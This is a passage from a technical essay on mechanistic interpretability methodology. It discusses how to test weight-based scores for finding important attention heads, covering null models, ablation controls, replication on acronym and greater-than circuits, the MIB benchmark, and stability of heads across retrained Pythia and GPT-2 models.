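| Re-initialised weights | the architecture | the score reflects only the network's layout, such as how many heads each head can feed |
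| Random matrices with the same singular values | the size of each matrix and how its strength is spread over directions | the score reflects only large or concentrated weights |
| Heads shuffled within each layer | all the scores, and the number of circuit heads per layer | the score reflects only depth |

For the re-initialised control, the researcher computes the score on a copy of GPT-2 small with fresh random weights and compares it with the same 26 labels. The copy has no IOI circuit, so any AUROC consistently above 0.5 comes from the layout. This test is necessary but easy to pass, because training changes the weights almost everywhere. Wang found that about 2% of head pairs in a random model with GPT-2's shape had links more than two standard deviations stronger than chance, compared with 55% for keys, 61% for queries and 25% for values in the trained model. A difference from a random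 network is therefore weak evidence about 26 particular heads. The random-weight control in Li and colleagues has the same limitation.

Random matrices with the same singular values are a more specific test. The researcher keeps the strengths from each matrix's singular value decomposition but points its directions at random, which destroys any alignment between heads. Wang proves that the squared composition score then averages exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, whatever the singular values are. The result also gives an exact variance, so there is no need to generate random matrices:

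$$z = \frac{\mathrm{CS}^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{CS}^2)}}$$

This null model is useful when even random matrices score high on a measure. Li's measure of how much of a QK matrix is asymmetric runs from 0 to 1, and a random matrix scores about 0.71. Without that baseline, a head that scores 0.70 could look strongly asymmetric when it is no more asymmetric than a random matrix.

In GPT-2 small, however, on Li's measures, 141 of the 144 trained heads differed from this null model, and on Wang's, 47% of the links were significantly stronger than it predicts. Because selecting links this way would keep nearly half of them, Wang uses the null model to describe the trained model and selects links by comparing them with other trained links across the same number of layers. This test is stricter, but it assumes that most links in each group are unremarkable, which nobody has checked by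 ablation.

Shuffling heads within each layer is the most relevant null model for a ranking. It preserves any advantage the score gets from depth, and randomises only which head in a layer has which score. Li and colleagues used such a baseline in Llama-3.1-8B, where heads come in groups of four that share their key and value matrices. When they sorted heads into communities by activity, an average of 79.5% of each group ended up in the same community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling within layers. The difference of 11 percentage points was far too large to be due to chance, but it was much weaker evidence that the method had found the groups than 79.5% would suggest without the baseline.

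In another test, Li and colleagues found that heads sharing a key matrix had nearly identical patterns of incoming key links, with an average similarity of 0.997, well above that of shuffled groups. They point out that this was expected by construction, because the heads share the matrix used to compute those links. A tiny p-value against a null model can therefore rule out chance without showing that the result is nontrivial.

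*B04 — Weight Alignment*, a test from the online framework Mechanistic Validity, measures how well the strongest directions of a circuit's heads line up and compares the result with random sets of heads. It treats a result more than two standard deviations above random sets as evidence of a coherent group. For the IOI circuit, the random sets should match the circuit's number of heads in each layer. Otherwise they would average about 6.5 heads in the last three layers, compared with the circuit's 13, and a difference in depth could look like coherence.

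With any of these null models, the researcher generates $B$ random versions and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random versions that do at least as well}\}}{B + 1}$$

With $B$ shuffled versions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. Shuffling takes so little compute that there's not much reason to stop at 20, and Li and colleagues use 10,000.

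### How well methods that run the model do

A useful score must beat depth and norm, and methods that run the model show how much better it could be. By November 2026, two of these methods had each produced a top ten made up entirely of heads on the published IOI list. If heads were independent, a random ranking would do this about seven times in a billion. Depth doesn't explain this result either, because ten random heads from the last layer would include only 2.5 circuit heads on average.

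One is Spectral Circuit Analysis, the gradient method of Zhang and colleagues. They took 100 IOI examples, wrote five paraphrases of each, and averaged the gradients over the paraphrases to reduce the influence of wording. For each layer's attention heads, they then used singular value decomposition to find directions shared by the gradients of different examples. A head scores highly if its layer's gradients agree across examples and the head accounts for a large part of the shared directions.

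The other is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, averaging them over several steps between the original prompt and an altered one. Unlike the spectral method, it needs matched pairs of prompts.

Both methods have a perfect top ten, but they differ in the rest of the ranking. Average precision, which is higher when all 26 circuit heads rank early, was 0.694 for the spectral method and between 0.86 and 0.89 for EAP-IG and its close relatives. A random ranking would get about 0.2. The spectral method ranked the name movers higher, at an average position of 2.3 against 6.3 for EAP-IG. It did worse between about the 15th and 50th places, where it missed the induction and duplicate-token heads that patching found. A score can therefore identify the heads near the output very well and still miss much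 of the circuit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler scores computed from the same gradients. Ranking heads by gradient size did about as well as a random ranking in their patching tests, and ranking them by how consistently the gradients pointed in one direction sometimes did worse. These results make it clearer that the decomposition was useful, but they didn't compare their method with depth or weight norm.

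A weight-based score can be useful without matching these methods, because it needs no task. But for a known task in a model this small, collecting gradients on 500 prompts takes little compute. Someone who proposes a weight-based score for finding the IOI heads should report how far it falls short of them and explain why avoiding the prompts is worth the loss.

### When the choice of control decides the result

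Researchers can also test a score by removing the heads it selects and comparing the damage with that from removing other heads. The result depends on which other heads they choose, as the ablations in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* show.

Wang built the map from weights alone, taking the links selected in GPT-2 small and using a standard algorithm to divide the connected heads into five communities, each with many links among its own members. Wang then ran the model to identify five induction heads, found that all five were in one community of 30 heads, and chose that community for the ablation. The choice of community therefore depended on the model's behaviour, although its membership was determined by the weights.

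The test prompts contained 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. A model can predict the second block only by copying, so the fall in prediction error from the first block to the second measures how well it copies. Wang calls this fall the induction gain. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages destroyed 94.7% of the gain in GPT-2 small. Doing the same to random sets with as many heads in each layer as the original 30 typically destroyed 1.9%.

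Some of that damage isn't evidence for the map, since removing just the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%. Better evidence comes from the other 25 heads, which the map had grouped with them. Removing those 25 destroyed 72.9%, while removing the matched random sets destroyed at most 3.5%. But that result depended heavily on the previous-token head 4.11. When it was left in place, removing the other 24 destroyed only 13.5%, while removing one of their random sets destroyed 36.1%.

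Each comparison used only five random sets, so by the formula above no p-value could be below 1/6. The gap between 72.9% and 3.5% is large enough to be convincing, but five sets are too few to judge a smaller difference. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 would require at least 19 sets.

Wang repeated the ablation in five more models with two kinds of control set. Size-matched sets contain as many heads as the community, taken from any layer but all from outside the community. Layer-matched sets also have the same number of heads in each layer as the community does.

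| Model | Heads in the community | Gain destroyed by removing it | Size-matched control | Layer-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 23.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 63.5% | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 90.5% |

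(Figures above 100% mean that the model predicted the second block worse than the first.)

Both controls support the same conclusion in GPT-2 small and medium, but they support opposite conclusions in Pythia-2.8B. There, the community looks essential for copying when compared with the size-matched control, but barely more important than the layer-matched control, a random set of heads from the same layers.

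Neither comparison is conclusive. The community contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers had too few other heads to build a layer-matched control without overlap. Half of that control, 222 of its 443 heads, came from the community. The layer-matched control's 90.5% could therefore mean that any large set of heads in those layers is essential, or that disrupting half of the community is enough to break copying. The size-matched control avoids the overlap, but its heads can come from layers that matter less for copying, so its 2.9% may partly reflect which layers were sampled.

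GPT-Neo-125M is a clearer failure, because removing random heads also destroyed most of the gain. Wang treats this result as a caveat rather than support. Removing the community also raised the error on ordinary text by 4.8 nats in GPT-2 large, compared with 0.5 in GPT-2 small, so much of the damage in the larger model was not specific to copying.

A fairer test in Pythia-2.8B would remove fewer heads. In each layer, the researcher could pick equal numbers of community heads and outsiders, as many as the smaller group allows. This would give two non-overlapping sets of 221 heads, matched layer by layer. If removing the community set did much more damage than removing the outsiders across many random draws, neither depth nor overlap could explain the difference.

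## Repeating the test on other circuits

A score that predicts importance better than depth and weight norm on the IOI heads may still depend on something peculiar to those heads. For example, several of them copy names, and the score could be high for the kind of weights that copying requires, whether or not a head is important. Testing a second circuit in the same model helps separate these explanations. It is also the informative replication that takes the least work, because the researcher already has scores for the model's weights and needs only new prompts and another round of ablations.

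Li and colleagues used only one circuit, IOI. They chose GPT-2 small for part of their work because it had a published circuit to compare against. *Every Component Is a Lookup* checks its attribution method on IOI and then repeats the check on a circuit that compares years.

### One ranking for every circuit

A score that takes no task as input ranks a model's heads the same way for every behaviour, so it can't rank the heads of two circuits perfectly unless one circuit contains the other. For example, if a model has 12 heads and two different circuits of three heads each, the top three heads in the ranking can match only one circuit.

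| Heads in A | Heads in B | Ranking, best first | AUROC for A | AUROC for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, then the rest | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, then the rest, then 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, then the rest | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4, then the rest | 1.00 | 0.96 |

If a score ranks circuit A's heads first, a test on A alone gives a perfect result whether circuit B's heads come next or last. Only a test on B can show whether the score finds important heads or just heads like those in A.

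With $K$ circuits of $m$ heads each, no heads in common and $N$ heads in the model, the highest possible average AUROC is

$$\frac{N - (K+1)\,m/2}{N - m}$$

Across five circuits of ten heads in GPT-2 small that share no heads, a single ranking can average at most 0.85. If the circuits together include every head in the model, every ranking averages exactly 0.5. A ranking can therefore score high on many circuits only if the circuits share heads or leave much of the model unused.

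AUROC can also be high when a score fails on a small circuit. Suppose a score ranks the 26 IOI heads first and then the eight heads of an unrelated circuit. Its AUROC for the smaller circuit is 0.81, although the top 26 places contain none of that circuit's heads. Its average precision is only 0.14, so both are worth reporting.

### Acronyms as a second circuit

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) maps a second behaviour in GPT-2 small. Given "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", the model should continue with W, V and Z. The prompts combine nouns at random so that the model can't rely on memorised acronyms.

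Activation patching identified eight heads. Four of them, 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, attend to the capital letter of the next word and appear to copy it. The other four, 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 and 5.8, help carry information about earlier words and have much smaller effects. When the researchers mean-ablated everything else, the eight heads did the task slightly better than the full model.

Five of the eight acronym heads (2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9 and 10.10) are also on the IOI list. Eight random heads would include 1.4 IOI heads on average, and five or more only about 0.5% of the time. Ranking the 26 IOI heads first, in random order, and shuffling the rest would give an average AUROC of 0.74 on acronyms, so a score should beat that baseline.

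A stricter test is to leave out the IOI heads and check whether the three new heads, 1.0, 8.11 and 11.4, outrank the 115 heads that are in neither circuit. With only three heads, the standard error is about 0.17, so the AUROC would need to reach roughly 0.83 to pass at the 5% level. The acronym circuit is more useful as a check on depth. Ranking heads by layer, latest first, gives an AUROC of 0.57 for this circuit, compared with 0.68 for IOI.

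*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) identifies another candidate, a circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The circuit's final MLPs contribute much of this behavior by raising the probability of later years. The circuit is therefore a harder test for scores that measure only links between heads, since a head can matter here through what it sends to an MLP.

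### Components that many tasks use

Tasks that look unrelated can depend on the same components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard parts of a school science exam. They used five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

They scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit was the set of components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They repeated this for individual MLP neurons. They scored components with EAP-IG and relevance patching, which passes a different signal backwards through the model.

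| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's list that is in the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the gap was close to zero under EAP-IG. These circuits were consistent across examples, but removing one task's circuit tended to hurt other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, and repeating the work with mean ablation supported the same conclusions.

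Overlap explains most of this. The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the index for two random sets that each contain $k$% of the components as about $k/(200-k)$, which is 0.05 for sets of 10%.

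Of the 17 components that appeared in all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attends mainly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to whatever the task requires, such as digits in addition and names in IOI. Because few of the shared components are heads, the overlap is probably less of a problem for a score that ranks only heads than the average overlap of 0.56 suggests. But components found in only one task's circuit weren't reliably specific to that task. Removing them usually hurt other tasks at least as much as their own, with addition as the clear exception.

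A score could therefore succeed on several circuits by finding general-purpose heads. Suppose several ten-head circuits in GPT-2 small share the same five heads. A score that ranked those five first and all other heads at random would get an AUROC of about 0.75 on every circuit, but each result would depend on the same five heads. To check for this, researchers can repeat each test without the shared heads. They can also measure each head's importance on ordinary text and test whether the score still predicts importance for the task after controlling for it. A score that finds only general-purpose heads doesn't find circuits, though it may still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding what to prune.

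There is also evidence that some heads are task-specific. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in five model variants, removing five heads selected for a task such as mathematics, code or rhyming greatly reduced performance on that task while leaving general language abilities largely intact. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and Subramani's findings, because a model can contain both components that every task needs and heads that matter to one task. Li and Subramani chose components by importance, which favours the first kind, whereas the compressed-sensing method selects the second. A task-free score gives every task the same ranking, which can't put each task's specialised heads first, so it will probably do better on circuits chosen by importance.

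### How different is a different circuit?

Using new prompts doesn't guarantee a new circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each operand. For each kind, Sun measured the importance of every connection in Gemma-2 2B, then grouped the kinds with similar importance rankings. Requiring a rank correlation of 0.6 gave about five groups, while requiring 0.4 gave only one. Because the number of circuits depends on the threshold, a test of a score on new prompts is more informative if it reports the correlation between importance measurements on the original and new prompts than if it just declares the circuits different.

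Two circuits can also contain different heads of the same type. Earlier work that Li and Subramani cite found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit are also used in a task about the colours of objects. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the two tasks' most important heads overlap less in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, the tasks share almost none of these heads, but most of the important heads in both are still movers, which copy a token to the output.

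The colour task would be a weak test of whether a score finds anything besides movers. In GPT-2 XL, the score could pass on an entirely new set of heads just because it is high for weights suited to copying. The second behaviour has to use a different operation as well as different heads to rule this out.

### What importance on a task leaves open

If ablating a head damages a second task, the head matters for that task, but it may do something different there. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined how far the usual evidence supports claims about a head's role. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five families of prompts: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It applied four tests:

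- Necessity: set the head's output to zero and compare the damage to the target family with the damage to other families.
- Decoding: check whether a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which computation the prompt requests.
- Reversal: ablate the head, restore its normal output in the same prompt, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
- Transfer: copy the head's output from an addition prompt, for example, into a matching subtraction prompt and see whether the model now adds.

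The ablation search covered 18 combinations of model and prompt family, including a control family of factual questions. In 13 of them, it found a set of up to five heads whose removal mainly hurt performance on the target family. Classifiers given the outputs of the selected heads identified the family with 76–93% accuracy. In eight cases that Quirke tabulates, restoring a head or set of heads while the model processed the prompt repaired at least 80% of the damage, but none of the eight passed the transfer test.

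A head in Qwen2.5-7B matters for clock arithmetic, and restoring its output repaired 82% of the damage. That output evidently carried something broader about the context than the instruction to add. Copying it from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying it from a prompt that requested the same computation as the target raised that log-probability by 1.338.

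The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and it may have missed some real effects. As a check, Quirke added a vector already known to specify a task. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke therefore leaves open the possibility that the heads carry a transferable instruction.

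A weight-based predictor of importance has to pass only a necessity test, because it predicts only importance. Success on a second circuit wouldn't show that high-scoring heads do the same job in both circuits. Head 9.9 probably copies in both the IOI and acronym tasks, but the evidence for this is its attention and its OV matrix, not its importance to the two tasks.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

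*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a ready-made set of further tests. Its circuit-localisation track uses four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the ARC science exam (easy and hard parts). The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed altered version for patching, and final scoring uses a private test set.

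A researcher can submit one importance number per component. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1% of the model, the top 0.2% and so on up to 50%, patches everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour survives:

$$f_k = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model, $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched, and $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the altered prompt. Two metrics summarise the results over all sizes:

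$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f_k\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f_k \rvert\, dk$$

The circuit-model distance (CMD) is more suitable than the circuit performance ratio (CPR) for a weight-based score that can't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best, while CPR favours components that help the model, so higher is better. The benchmark also counts MLPs as components, so a score that covers only heads needs a separate rule for ranking MLPs.

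GPT-2 small gets 92% on IOI but no more than 10% on any other task, so the benchmark has no second circuit to test in that model. Llama-3.1 8B is the only model with published results on all five tasks. A task-free score would give the same ranking for each of them. But the five tasks probably don't amount to five separate replications, because three are multiple-choice tests. In Li and Subramani's models, the circuits for the two parts of ARC overlapped heavily, with a Jaccard index between 0.76 and 0.96.

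*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The leaderboard stayed open afterwards. Apart from a random baseline, every method in the results runs the model, so a weight-only entry would be new.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best CMD was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for ordinary EAP-IG and 0.75 for the random baseline. That leaves little room for improvement, but the other tasks still show differences between the methods. One entry, which removed connections whose effects changed sign between samples, had a CMD of 0.01 on both IOI and arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B. On the multiple-choice colour task in the same model, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.13 or 0.14 for EAP-IG, depending on the version. By CPR, however, the entry did better than EAP-IG on that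 task.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, which avoids unreliable labels. On that model, the best published method had an AUROC of 0.81 for identifying connections. If a score did well on GPT-2 small's published list but badly on this model, it might have matched the list's errors, or it might depend on features that ordinary training produces and this training doesn't.

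### Choosing the circuits

A few well-chosen circuits are worth more than a long list of similar ones. The set should meet five criteria:

- The behaviours should require different operations. Acronyms and IOI both involve copying, while comparing years does not rely mainly on it.
- The important heads should be at different depths. At least one circuit should have most of its heads in early layers, where a score that tracks lateness will do badly.
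- The circuits should have few heads in common. IOI and acronyms have a Jaccard index of 0.17, about four times what chance would give, so they fall short on this criterion.
- The designer of the score should not have consulted at least one of the circuits while developing it. IOI can't fill this role for most existing scores.
- The score should be expected to fail on at least one circuit. A score based on links between heads should do worse on comparing years, where the MLPs matter more. If it does equally well there, something other than those links, such as depth, may explain its success.

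Few behaviours have circuits that were mapped by hand, so the labels for a new circuit will often come from an automated search, which can miss heads. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a search on IOI found nine heads, all among the 26 on the published list. A high-scoring head missing from an automated list therefore needs its own ablation before it counts as an error by the predictor.

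The circuit found also depends on the search method. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. If all the labels come from one method, a score could appear to generalise because it matches that method's biases. Ablating every head directly avoids depending on either method, and is feasible in a model as small as GPT-2 small.

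## Repeating the test on retrained and resized models

Even a score that predicts importance for several circuits in GPT-2 small has been tested on only one set of trained weights. Repeating the test on seed replicates, which are copies of the model retrained with different random seeds, shows whether the result holds across runs of the same training recipe (the architecture, data, optimiser and settings) or only in one run.

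The seed usually controls both the starting weights and the order of the training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both to train nine new copies of each of five small Pythia models. Copies of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Copies with similar average accuracy can therefore behave differently on particular prompts, so a researcher should check that each copy can do the task before measuring which of its heads matter.

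### Comparing copies without using head numbers

Because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, neither the head numbers nor the published list of IOI heads carries over to a retrained copy. The researcher has to repeat the whole test in each copy:

1. Confirm that the copy does the task.
2. Compute the score from the copy's own weights, using the formula fixed in advance.
3. Ablate each head in that copy and measure its importance in the same way as before.
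4. Calculate the rank correlation between score and importance across all heads, and again within layers to remove the effect of depth.

This gives one correlation per copy, and the replication compares these correlations. The heads in one copy do not have to correspond to those in another.

Matching heads between copies is still useful for working out why a score failed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, match heads by their attention patterns. These are directly comparable because every copy reads the same tokens. They run the same prompts through two copies and take the cosine similarity between the patterns of each pair of heads in the same layer:

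$$s_{ij}^{(m,n)} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\!\big(A_i^{m}(p),\, A_j^{n}(p)\big), \qquad S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_j\, s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$$

Here $A_i^m(p)$ is the pattern of head $i$ in copy $m$ on prompt $p$, written as one long vector, and $N$ is the number of copies. The head's stability, $S_i$, is its similarity to its best match in each other copy, averaged over those copies.

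This method compares only where heads attend, so two matched heads could have very different OV matrices, which determine what they copy. It also favours common patterns. If half the heads in a layer attend mainly to the first token, each will have a close match in any other copy. Comparing a head's best match in another copy with its best match among its own neighbours would show how much of the similarity is specific to that head.

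### How stable attention heads are

Bali and colleagues trained 12 small transformer designs, with two, four or eight layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and with or without MLPs. They used two optimisers, Adam and AdamW, which adds weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at every step. They trained 50 copies of each of the 24 combinations of design and optimiser, plus five copies per optimiser of a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small, making 1,210 networks in all.

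Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Matching heads across layers raised stability only slightly, and most heads' best match was still in the same layer.

Some of the dip may come from the matching method, because middle-layer heads also resembled their own neighbours least and so had fewer similar heads to match with. The values also depend on the prompts, as stability fell sharply when prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. A figure of 0.70 is therefore useful for comparing layers on the same prompts, but it doesn't mean that 70% of heads recur.

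AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, while leaving prediction quality almost unchanged. The benefit was small in shallow models with MLPs. A predictor's success across copies could therefore depend on the optimiser, even when the models perform about equally well.

Bali and colleagues also looked for a sign of instability in the weights. Layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.82 in the two 12-layer versions and between −0.03 and −0.84 in the 8-layer ones. These correlations are across layers, so they don't show which heads within a layer will be unstable. The size of a query matrix is also partly arbitrary, because a change in the key matrix can cancel out a change in that size.

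The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. The researchers compared streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in two models. CKA and the attention measure have different scales, so the size of the gap in stability is hard to interpret. CKA also ignores rotations, so two models can have a high CKA even if they store the same information along different directions.

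A rotation would ruin a score that looks for particular directions learned from GPT-2 small, but not one that multiplies two heads' matrices. If $R$ rotates the whole stream, each head's matrix $W$ becomes $R W R^{\top}$, and the numerator of the composition score stays the same:

$$\lVert (R W_{OV} R^{\top})^{\top} (R W_{QK}' R^{\top}) \rVert_F = \lVert R\, W_{OV}^{\top} W_{QK}'\, R^{\top} \rVert_F = \lVert W_{OV}^{\top} W_{QK}' \rVert_F$$

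The norms in the denominator don't change either. Composition scores can therefore be compared across copies without first aligning their residual streams.

### What this means for a predictor tested on one run

In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through the network. In GPT-2 small, that range covers layers 4 to 8, which contain nine of the 26 IOI heads: previous-token head 4.11 and all the induction and S-inhibition heads. These heads are in the part of the network where a retrained copy is most likely to differ, though nobody has shown that the heads themselves are unstable.

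Instability matters more if the unstable heads are also important. To test whether they are, Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero, measured the rise in perplexity (a measure of prediction error), and correlated that rise with the head's stability within each layer. The correlation tended to become more negative in deeper layers, so unstable heads mattered relatively more there. This evidence is weak because the correlations were small and noisy, and with only eight heads in a layer, chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.38. The rise in perplexity may also reflect the disruption caused by zeroing a head's output rather than what the head contributed.

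If the trend is real, some of the late-layer heads that a predictor most needs to identify are also the least likely to reappear in the same form. A retrained copy might use different heads with different attention patterns, and the score could still rank the new important heads near the top. But a score developed on one run could also reflect features peculiar to that run's important heads, and a test on the same run can't distinguish these possibilities. The plain-language summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* similarly concludes that researchers should check whether circuits reliably appear in independently trained copies.

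### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott examined one simple type of head in nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. At 16 points in training, he measured how strongly each head attended to the preceding token in sentences from English stories, then recorded the highest value in each model.

Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two copies of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. In larger models, the behaviour appeared slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. Its location was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, for example, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others.

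The correlations may overstate the agreement. Eleven of the 16 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so any two curves that start flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Each curve also follows whichever head is strongest at each checkpoint, so the correlation can be high even if the strongest head changes during training. Trott didn't ablate the heads, so the experiment shows that the attention pattern recurs but not that the models rely on it equally.

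The variation in location is a reason to recompute a weight-based predictor's depth baseline in every copy. If the important heads form in different layers, ranking heads by layer could do well in one copy and badly in another. A score that predicts well because it tracks depth would then be inconsistent across seeds, while a score that identifies the heads themselves should be less affected.

### Larger models and longer training

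Earlier evidence suggested more consistency. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied four tasks throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters: IOI, comparing years, choosing a pronoun and making a verb agree with its subject. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG, the gradient-based search described earlier, to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

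Similar types of heads appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Name movers, for example, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. To check whether the models also combined these heads in the same way, the researchers worked out the IOI algorithm in Pythia-160M and tested each of its steps in models up to 2.8B. (The 70M model never learned the task.) For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced the same target. Most of these ratios were above 50%, and the ratio for the heads that write the answer was above 70%.

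The heads filling these roles changed even within a single training run. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 promoted the next item in a sequence until head 11.0 took over that role late in training. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable throughout.

Head 4.6 stopped acting as a name mover during training, so a researcher could test the score without retraining the model. They could compute the head's score at checkpoints before and after the change, and ablate the head at both to measure its importance. If its importance fell but its score didn't, the score would be missing something that affects importance. But checkpoints from one run aren't independent, so 20 of them still count as one model.

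The circuits also differed between models. Pythia-160M's IOI circuit had no duplicate-token heads, unlike the larger models' circuits. Heads that suppress repeated words lower the right answer's score in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers, but in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong answer's score. A predictor of signed importance could therefore fail in Pythia even if it found the right heads, so it would help to also report results for the size of the effect, ignoring its sign.

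Circuits also tended to contain more components in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.9 for comparing years, 0.72 for IOI and for verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With at most six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the result for comparing years is significant by itself. Still, a test that always selects the top 26 heads would be a poor choice for a larger model. Selecting a fixed share of heads is better, and a rank correlation needs no cutoff.

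### Why some studies find stability and others don't

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compared different things.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | model size and training time | types of heads and how they work together | mostly consistent |
| Trott | seed and model size | strongest previous-token attention in the model | consistent timing, variable location |
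| Bali and colleagues | seed, within each design | each head's whole attention pattern | consistent in early layers, less so in the middle |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | sample of prompts, in the same model | lists of connections | overlap from 0.80 down to 0.39 |

All four results would make sense if models tend to learn the same algorithm but distribute it differently across their heads. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Tigges and colleagues had only one run per size, so they couldn't measure variation between seeds, and neither Trott nor Bali and colleagues tested whether retrained copies use the same algorithm for a task.

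The last row shows why comparing circuits across seeds requires caution. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that repeated searches of the same model found different but equally effective circuits, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80 in Pythia-70M but only 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B. An overlap of 0.39 between two retrained copies might therefore reflect only noise in the search. Repeating the search within each copy gives a baseline for judging the overlap between copies.

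None of these four studies checked a weight-based score against ablation effects across seeds. The closest evidence comes from Pythia models of several sizes, where induction heads had higher composition scores with earlier previous-token heads. That evidence covers one run per size and tests whether the score reflects a head's type, not its importance.

### Which models to use

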